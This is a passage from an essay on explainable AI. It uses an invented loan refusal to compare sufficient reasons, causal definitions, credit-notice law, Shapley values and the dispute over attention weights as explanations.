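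The complete reason is the best candidate so far for a unique explanation. It is true, includes every minimal reason, and doesn't require choosing between income and employment. It resembles a small version of Railton's ideal text, and each sufficient reason gives part of it. But it is unique only relative to several other choices.

The reasons depend partly on which inputs count as possible, so they can change even when the program and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the lender accepts guarantors only from applicants with an adequate income, so nobody with a low income can apply with a guarantor. A low income alone is then sufficient for a refusal, and "low income, no guarantor" is no longer a minimal reason.

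Another choice is what kind of statement can serve as a reason. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a "general reason", whose sufficient reasons can be weaker and more informative than ordinary ones. Suppose the application form records employment as none, short or long, and the applicant has none. An ordinary sufficient reason contains the fact that the applicant has no employment. A general one can contain the weaker fact that the applicant's employment is not long, from which the applicant also learns that a short job would not have helped. Both reasons are true, so the complete reason is a clear case of relative uniqueness and does not support absolute uniqueness.

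### Who shortens the formula

With three features, a lender could send every applicant the complete reason, but this soon becomes impractical with more. Suppose there are n separate routes to approval, each with two conditions, and an applicant fails every condition. A sufficient reason for refusal must contain one failed condition from each route, so there are 2ⁿ sufficient reasons. Ten routes give 1,024, and twenty routes, with only 40 features, give 1,048,576. But there are only n minimal changes, because completing any one route is enough for approval.

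Other rules make both lists long. If approval requires any 11 of 20 conditions and the applicant meets none, any 10 failures are enough to guarantee a refusal, which gives 184,756 sufficient reasons. Meeting any 11 conditions would lead to approval, which gives 167,960 minimal changes.

Once someone has converted a classifier into a suitable logical circuit, Darwiche and Hirth can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. They can also find the facts that appear in every sufficient reason without listing the reasons. In the loan case, the only such fact is the missing guarantor. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives an efficient way to find all the contrastive explanations, but no such method is available for finding all the sufficient reasons. *ReasonX* (2026) describes computing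 sufficient reasons as generally intractable.

None of this determines what a lender should put in a refusal letter. Preferring the shorter explanation would not decide between the two sufficient reasons for the refusal, because each has two facts. The shortest change is to find a guarantor, but that is of little use to an applicant who knows nobody willing to be one.

The choice can also affect whether a decision looks fair. Darwiche and Hirth imagine a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so her admission has two sufficient reasons: grades with exam, and grades with hometown. Giving only the second would wrongly suggest that her hometown made a difference, when her grades and exam result were enough. But leaving it out would hide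 that the college favours people from rich hometowns, which matters to other applicants. The complete reason avoids both problems, but shortening it to either sufficient reason brings one of them back.

### Factors that change nothing on their own

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. In the loan case, only the missing guarantor passes this test. With an adequate income, the applicant would still have been refused because of short employment, and with long employment, the applicant would still have been refused because of low income. Neither counts as a cause under this test, though changing both would have led to approval, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

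The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2005 that deals with such cases. It allows us to test a factor in an altered situation, called a contingency. Leaving out some technical detail, a factor is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is a contingency in which changing the factor changes the outcome, while the contingency without that change leaves the outcome as it was.
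3. No part of the factor would meet these conditions by itself.

Under the contingency that employment is long, the program still refuses an applicant with a low income but approves one with an adequate income, so the low income is a cause. The same argument applies to the short employment. The missing guarantor is a cause without any contingency, so the refusal has three causes.

Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. We can no longer suppose that employment is long when we test income, so the low income is not a cause by itself. The low income and short employment together are one cause, and the missing guarantor is another. These causes correspond exactly to the two minimal changes. Each definition gives a definite answer, but the program gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

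Both definitions can also reflect the order of a program's checks. Suppose the program first checks for a guarantor, then checks income, and stops as soon as the result is certain. It refuses this applicant after checking income and never checks employment. If we include these steps in the causal model, low income is a cause and short employment is not. On the 2015 version, we can hold fixed the fact that the employment check did not reject the applicant, and an adequate income would then have led to approval. Longer employment would have made no difference, because the program would still have stopped at income.

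A program that checks employment before income gives the reverse answer. Both programs approve and refuse exactly the same people, so they share the same complete reason, which depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs. These causes also depend on the steps in between. This raises a difficulty for the argument from determinism, which relies on there being one computation. If the explanation has to follow the computation, a programmer could change the reason for a refusal by swapping two checks, without changing anyone's result.

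### What lenders must tell applicants

American and European law both require companies to explain some automated credit decisions. The main American rule is Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty Broniatowski quotes, to disclose the principal reasons and the factors actually considered, comes from this rule. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must also be specific, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

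The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the invented loan, a notice could therefore list income, length of employment and lack of a guarantor. This would name every relevant feature without telling the applicant that a guarantor would be enough and that a better income alone would not. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, in which rejected applicants were expected to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". The list of three factors shows where the applicant's credit status is deficient better than it shows how.

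For scoring systems, the interpretation expressly declines to require any one method of choosing the reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, and they can disagree. Suppose a lender awards points for income and employment and requires a total of 34. An applicant gets 10 points for each:

| | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 10 | 10 |
| Average for applicants at or just above the pass mark | 20 | 14 |
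| Average for all applicants | 18 | 25 |

One method compares the applicant with those who only just passed. The applicant is 10 points behind them on income and 4 on employment, so income comes first. The other method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The applicant is then 8 points behind on income and 15 on employment, so employment comes first. The interpretation allows either method, and any other whose results are substantially similar to those of one of them. The result depends on the comparison group, as it does with Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution.

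American law is stricter about which part of the process led to the refusal. Some lenders score an applicant first and then have a person judge the application. If the applicant passes the score but fails the judgement, the lender's stated reasons must come from the judgement, even if the score used the same factors. If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. These rules follow the steps of the decision, as the causal definitions do. If a lender's program stopped after checking income, the lender would probably find it hard to defend "short employment" as a factor it had actually considered.

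The interpretation also covers applications with missing information. If the employment field is blank but the applicant has a low income and no guarantor, the program can refuse the loan whatever the missing answer is. The lender must then give the real reasons and cannot just call the application incomplete. If the income is adequate and there is no guarantor, the result depends on the missing answer, so there is not yet a decision to explain. *ReasonX* makes the related point that sufficient reasons are not defined for incomplete inputs, because different ways of completing them can lead to different results.

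These requirements survived the CFPB's April 2026 amendments to the regulation. The core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and two organisations challenged them in court in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

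In an earlier circular, the CFPB told lenders that use complex algorithms not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons if the items did not accurately describe their actual reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew this circular and a related one on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not question their content in the withdrawal notice. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the regulation.

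*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the leading European case, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather than the EU's AI Act, which has its own provision on explanations. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to do.

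In February 2025, the CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to explain the procedure instead of disclosing the algorithm. The Court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a contrastive explanation.

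Both legal systems presuppose that there is a fact about what the company did, but neither presupposes a single correct explanation of it. American law accepts different methods of selecting the principal reasons, and the European judgment allows different descriptions of the same procedure. In the invented loan case, either arrangement of the complete reason would seem to satisfy the European standard if the lender put it into plain words. A simpler rule that matched most of the program's past decisions would not, because it would not be the procedure the lender actually applied.

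## Shapley values: a proof of uniqueness and the choices it leaves open

The complete reason for the loan refusal includes every relevant fact about the applicant, but not how much each fact counted. Feature attributions measure that, and one popular way to calculate them relies on a theorem from game theory. This theorem is the clearest formal support for the idea that a prediction has exactly one explanation.

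### Dividing up a refusal

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide what a group earns among its members. A game, in this theory, is a rule v that gives the earnings of every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, and credit each player with the rise in earnings on arrival. The rise can depend on who is already there, so Shapley's method averages it over every possible order. For player i among n players, the average is

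φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

For the loan refusal, the players are the applicant's three facts. We start with an approved applicant who has an adequate income, long employment and a guarantor, and swap in the refused applicant's facts one at a time. At some point approval turns into refusal, and the fact we have just swapped in gets the credit:

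| Order in which we swap in the facts | Fact that turns approval into refusal |
|---|---|
| Income, employment, guarantor | No guarantor |
| Employment, income, guarantor | No guarantor |
| Income, guarantor, employment | No guarantor |
| Employment, guarantor, income | No guarantor |
| Guarantor, income, employment | Low income |
| Guarantor, employment, income | Short employment |

The missing guarantor gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share of the refusal is 2/3. The low income and the short employment each get 1/6.

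Other ways of dividing the refusal are easy to invent, such as giving each fact a third. Shapley's theorem, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates, rules them out. Only one method of division meets all four of these conditions, or axioms, in every game:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
2. Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
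3. Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
4. Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

The proof uses simple games in which the group earns 1 if everyone in a certain set has arrived, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the set get nothing, by the dummy axiom. Players inside it split the 1 equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games, with only one possible set of weights, so linearity determines its shares.

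In the loan case, the program refuses once we swap in the missing guarantor and either of the other two facts. This game is the sum of the simple game for guarantor and income and the one for guarantor and employment, minus the one for all three, which we would otherwise count twice. The guarantor's share is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and income's share is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For this game, only these shares satisfy the four axioms.

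### From games to predictions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the theorem to machine learning. They considered explanations that start from a base value and add one number for each feature that is present. Six existing methods, including LIME, had this form. They set out three properties that such an explanation should have. The total should equal the model's output, and a missing feature should get zero. The third property, consistency, is that a feature's number should not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties, and called their method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

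This version of the theorem has a gap. Lundberg and Lee claimed that they did not need symmetry as a separate condition, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. To apply their idea to the loan, suppose a method always swaps in the facts in the order guarantor, income, employment. It has all three properties, but it attributes the whole refusal to low income and none of it to short employment, although the rule treats the two alike. The gap is easy to close by adding a form of symmetry to the list, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with that addition.

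A more important limitation is that Lundberg and Lee claim uniqueness only "for a given simplified input mapping", which is a rule for what the model receives when some features are missing. If workers stay at home, we can observe what the others earn without them. But a loan program needs an entry in every field, so somebody has to decide what to enter for a missing fact. That decision defines the game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that the theorem assumes a fixed game and leaves the choice of game open.

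### Three reference applicants

One simple rule is to fill in missing facts from a reference input, a case with which we compare the one at hand. The calculation above used a reference applicant with all three advantages. The program would also approve someone with an adequate income and long employment but no guarantor, or someone with only a guarantor. Each of these gives a different division of the same refusal:

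| Approved reference applicant | Low income | Short employment | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three advantages | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Adequate income and long employment only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second reference applicant has no guarantor either, so the missing guarantor cannot account for any difference between that applicant and the refused one. The third has the same income and employment as the refused applicant, so only the guarantor can account for the difference. All three rows are correct, and each satisfies Shapley's axioms. The reference applicant serves as van Fraassen's contrast class. The full question is why the program refused this applicant when it would have approved the reference applicant.

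Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. They suggest that a refused applicant probably wants an explanation based on things the applicant can change, such as whether they have a high school diploma. Choosing a reference with the applicant's age, for example, ensures that age gets no share. They admit that sometimes no reference is more compelling than another, and offer averaging over many references as an alternative. Averaging the three rows gives 2/9 each to income and employment and 5/9 to the guarantor. But this division depends on which references are in the pool, just as the order of the reasons under Regulation B could depend on the comparison group.

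Even with a fixed reference, more than one explanation is possible, because more than one set of axioms is reasonable. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the method used here, which they call Baseline Shapley, with Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features from their reference values to their actual values together and adds up each one's effect along the way. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero for both, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46.

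Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley each have a uniqueness theorem. Both theorems require linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and independence from units of measurement. The Integrated Gradients theorem also requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the shares are proportional to the features' values, here 5 to 1. The Baseline Shapley theorem instead requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its share. Neither theorem justifies choosing its extra condition over the other's.

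A further choice is which of the model's outputs to explain. A credit model may calculate log-odds (a scale on which the contributions of features often add up), convert them into a probability, and compare the probability with a threshold to reach a decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature could differ among these three outputs of one model, and that a feature's contribution could even change sign. They concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. This counts against absolute uniqueness but not against relative uniqueness, because "why this probability?" and "why this decision?" are different questions.

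The shares can also depend on how the model is written. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, works through the network piece by piece. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with the product x₁x₂x₃, where every feature is 1 and every reference value is 0. If the program multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the piecewise method gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the method gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Applying the Shapley formula to the whole function gives each feature 1/3 in both cases. The same difficulty arose with the two loan programs that check income and employment in different orders.

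### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Features in real data are often related, which creates another choice. Suppose a model's output is x₁, the income on an application form, shifted so that its average is 0. A second field, x₂, contains a copy of x₁, but the model doesn't use it. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and we want to divide it between the two fields.

We can break the link between the fields and fill in each missing one separately with values from other applicants. Knowing x₂ then tells us nothing about x₁, so x₂ adds nothing and the shares are (1, 0). Or we can keep the link and use only values that fit what we already know. Then learning either field first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and learning the other adds nothing. Each field comes first in half of the orders, so the shares are (1/2, 1/2).

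Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the links between features kept, but some of their methods for calculating the values assume that the features are independent, which amounts to breaking the links. The two rules agree when the features are independent and otherwise define different games. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each rule has its uses. Breaking the links is true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, whereas keeping them is true to the data because it accounts for the relations between features.

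One of their examples is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model does not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI gets no credit when the links are broken. When they are kept, it gets some because it correlates with features the model uses, and the other features' shares fall. The result therefore also depends on which features are on the list. In the income example, x₁ would get a share of 1 on its own, 1/2 with one copy on the list and 1/3 with two.

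Chen and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and measured how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the ranking from the rule that breaks the links between features. This is more an illustration than an independent test, because that ranking was bound to do well. For this kind of model, a feature's Shapley value under that rule is exactly the change in log-odds from setting the feature to its average.

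For the second task, they took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Keeping the links recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes the model had left out. But this task was to find the genes that affect the drug response, whether or not the model uses them. If the aim is to explain the model's output, (1, 0) is the better answer in the income example, because changing x₂ alone would not affect that output.

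Keeping the links could still reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender that leaves such a feature out of a model, which nevertheless depends on it through correlated features. Breaking the links, however, can test the model on impossible inputs, such as an applicant whose copied income differs from the original. A complicated model might behave strangely on these inputs, and that would affect the shares.

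Estimating the links from data is also difficult. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a dataset in which no two people share an exact value for any feature. One value is then enough to identify a person, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, and every feature gets an equal share whatever the model does. Their model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, used only three of ten features. Keeping the links gave the seven unused features credit too, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten shares identical. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but someone has to decide how similar they must be.

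A third rule uses causes instead of correlations. Under the approach in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), x₂ would get a share of 1/2 if changing it changed x₁, but nothing if the influence ran only from x₁ to x₂. Using this rule requires knowing the causal relations between the features, which the model does not contain. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, correlational and causal filling as the three common options. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the right way to turn a model into a game controversial.

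The uniqueness theorem excludes every other division of a given game, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they say that the variety of games makes the result "meaningless". But the theorem cannot justify a particular set of shares to someone who doubts that the game was the right one.

### Shares and sufficient reasons

Shapley values and sufficient reasons can seem to give rival explanations of a decision. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) describe them as two different ground truths in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*. In their example, a program scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film nice and, in fact, very good scores 0.9.

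The words "very" and "good" together are enough for this score, but neither is enough alone, so they form the minimal sufficient subset, which excludes "nice". With missing words left out, the Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times as much as "very" because "nice" alone would raise the score to 0.7, while "very" has no effect without "good".

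Camburu and colleagues show that neither kind of explanation is always enough. Another of their imagined programs adds up the opinions in a beer review, which praises the appearance (+1) and the smell (+0.6) and criticises the taste (−0.6). The total is 1, and "amazing appearance" alone would give the same score, so the sufficient subset omits the smell and the taste. The Shapley explanation includes both but does not show that they cancel exactly. Someone who has both explanations can work this out, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other. The two ground truths are therefore better understood as correct answers to two questions: which words are enough for the score, and how much each word contributes on average as we add them in different orders.

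Readers can easily confuse these questions. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva found classifiers for which exact Shapley values give more importance to features with no influence on a prediction than to the features with the most influence. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes-or-no features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1, whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where x₁ alone guarantees the output. The game gives each coalition the average output over all inputs that match the known features:

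| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

If we learn x₁ first, the average rises by 1/4. If we learn it second, the average falls by 1/4. These cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 1/2 and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets 1/4. (Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs up to 0.5 apart as the same, which would strictly make x₂ = 1 sufficient too, since 3/2 and 1 are exactly 0.5 apart. Any smaller tolerance avoids this.)

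The scores are correct for this game, but they would mislead anyone who took a score of 0 to mean that x₁ did not matter. Létoffé and colleagues attribute this problem to the game rather than to Shapley's formula, and they propose several new games. In one, a coalition has a value of 1 if its facts guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, which gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0 in the example. They prove that under this game a feature scores zero exactly when it appears in no sufficient reason, and that a matching game built from changes that alter the output gives the same scores.

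For the loan refusal, this new game gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as using the reference applicant with all three advantages. They match because the loan rule never penalises an advantage, so a set of facts guarantees a refusal exactly when the program would refuse even if everything else were in the applicant's favour. With this game, one can accept both Shapley's axioms and the logic of sufficient reasons. But the new scores can be much harder to compute, even for some classifiers whose usual scores are easy to compute.

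### When the same method disagrees with itself

Software often estimates Shapley values by random sampling because exact calculation takes too long. Sixteen features have 65,536 coalitions, and for each one the software has to run the model many times with different values for the missing features. It therefore uses a limited number of coalitions and takes the missing values from a background sample of past cases. Two runs can then give different explanations even though the model is deterministic and the input is the same.

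Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters using four datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. In one set of comparisons, they kept the trained model fixed and ran the estimator five times on each test case, with a different background sample of 100 cases each time. In another, they retrained the model and kept the estimator's settings fixed. Repeating the estimate caused more disagreement than retraining the model on the two larger datasets, while retraining generally caused more on the two smaller ones.

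With the trained model fixed, pairs of runs on the same case differed this often for a neural network called FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Different top three features | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit (988 loan applicants) | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes (392 patients) | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers) | 49% | 42.9% |

In one case from the German data, the network gave an applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the three highest-scoring features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. The scores were small and close together, so modest errors were enough to reorder them. Across the five runs, savings scored between 0.028 and 0.065 and the credit amount between 0.018 and 0.088.

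Hwang and colleagues call such explanations "internally valid", but two different estimates of the same number cannot both be exactly right. When they used the full training data and every coalition for the diabetes models, the disagreement fell to roughly zero. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background sample from 100 cases to 1,600 cut the disagreement over the top three from 49 to 19 per cent. This is what we would expect if the runs were noisy measurements of one definite quantity. The disagreement therefore does not threaten relative uniqueness, though it is a good reason not to base a refusal letter on a single run.

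Agreement between runs can be just as misleading. Some software replaces the background data with a summary made by K-means, a method that groups similar cases and represents each group by a typical one. Using the summary made repeated runs much more consistent. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full data in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random samples. The summary is a different reference from the full data, so the runs agreed on Shapley values for a slightly different comparison.

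### Choosing the reference for a reason

The choice of reference applicant comes closer to being a counterexample to relative uniqueness, because more computing power would not make the answers agree. Two people could agree on the model, the applicant, the three features and Shapley's axioms, and still disagree about whether the missing guarantor accounts for all of the refusal or none of it. Their answers contradict each other only if they leave out the reference. The missing guarantor accounts for none of the difference from an approved applicant without a guarantor, and all of the difference from an approved applicant with only a guarantor. Once they specify the reference and every other choice, only one division is correct.

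This defence also lets people choose whichever reference gives the answer they want. A lender that would rather not mention guarantors could compare every refused applicant with approved applicants who had none, and truthfully report that guarantors had a share of zero. That would rig the question in the same way as the one about the green car. It would help if the lender had a reason for its choice that did not depend on the answer. For example, if this applicant knows nobody willing to act as guarantor, an approved applicant without one is the natural comparison. If the lender has no such reason, it could give the shares for several references and name each one.

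## The dispute over attention weights: must an explanation exclude its rivals?

To calculate Shapley values, software has to run a model on many altered inputs. Some neural networks for text seem to offer an easier explanation, because they already compute a weight for every word when they make a prediction. In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether these attention weights explain the prediction. Much of the disagreement was about whether a good explanation has to be the only one.

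The networks in both papers were mainly recurrent, which means they go through a text word by word and carry information along. At each word t they produce a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state. It can contain information about the other words as well as its own. The attention mechanism then gives each hidden state a weight αₜ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The prediction is

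ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ),

where θ is a list of learned parameters and σ turns the result into a probability. If there are only two classes, θ · hₜ is a single number for each word, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these numbers.

Suppose the network estimates the probability that a film review is positive. This small example uses three words with invented numbers: −4 for "waste", −4 for "was" and +1 for "movie". "Was" has the same number as "waste" because the hidden state for "was" has picked up information from "waste" nearby.

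| Weight on "waste" | Weight on "was" | Weight on "movie" | Weighted average | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% |

People often display attention weights as a heat map that colours the words with the highest weights. A heat map of the first row would highlight "waste" and a heat map of the second would highlight "was", but the prediction is the same in both cases.

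### Testing the weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. The reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), calls these conditions consistency and exclusivity.

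To test consistency, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input at one word changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when we delete the word. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means two rankings agree on the order of about 68 per cent of pairs. On forum posts about hockey and baseball, the figures were mostly close to 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

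When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient on IMDb rose sharply, to about 0.65. They suspected that recurrent networks showed weaker correlations because each hidden state mixes information from the whole text, while a heat map assigns that state's weight to a single word.

To test exclusivity, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had received a large share. They then searched, text by text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search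 came close to this maximum.

In one negative review, the network's own weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was". The predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 in both cases. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so the heat map was misleading. There were exceptions, such as when the network predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

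### "An explanation; not the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, and the trained network never computed the altered weights, which came from a search. They also thought the search was bound to succeed. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the network takes a weighted average of their numbers. A great many sets of weights add up to 1 and give roughly the right average. In their view, people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights does not refute it.

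They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the network needs attention. They measured performance by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped both of their news datasets because these couldn't help settle the question. On the diabetes summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

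The second test retrains the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights changed little on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They already varied a lot on summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, so the very different weights found by the search are less impressive there.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to imitate the predictions of the first while using different weights. Its training minimised

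TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the new network and b the original. TVD measures the distance between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and λ sets how much the second term counts. One such adversarial network had an F1 of 0.905 on IMDb, against 0.902 for the original. Their predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, but the divergence between their weights was 0.615, not far below the maximum. A network can therefore compute very different weights itself and still make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this gives some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

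The fourth test checks whether the weights are useful to another model. They trained a simpler network that sees each word on its own, and they fixed its attention weights in advance. These are its F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
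| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the original weights were the best guide, and the adversarial ones were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures meaningful information about the words, and that an adversary cannot easily reproduce this information.

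This is good evidence that the original weights pick out informative words, but weaker evidence about how either recurrent network reached its predictions. In the invented review, weight on "was" works for a recurrent network because the hidden state there contains information from "waste", but it would be useless for a network that processes "was" alone. The adversarial weights could therefore be a poor guide for the simpler network and still accurately show where the adversarial network got its information.

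The Anemia task, which is to tell acute from chronic anaemia in discharge summaries, is an exception even to the claim about informative words, because both sets of weights were equally good guides. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that many positive cases in the data contain a few telltale words, and that the adversarial weights were closer to the originals than on the other tasks. But the divergence was still about 0.58, compared with just over 0.61 on IMDb, so two quite different sets of weights were equally useful.

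### What consistency and exclusivity assume

Consistency is a reasonable condition only if the methods measure the same thing. Suppose the network uses the weights in the second row of the invented example. Attention ranks "was" first. Leave-one-out could rank "waste" first, because deleting "waste" would also change the hidden state at "was". Both rankings would be right, since attention shows where the network collected the information and leave-one-out shows which word it depended on. In a network that processes words separately, the two are nearly the same, which fits the higher correlations Jain and Wallace found in such networks.

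"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that neither the gradient nor leave-one-out is the ground truth, and that how strongly attention weights should correlate with them is subjective. Low correlations are still a good reason not to read an attention heat map as a prediction of what would happen if we deleted a word.

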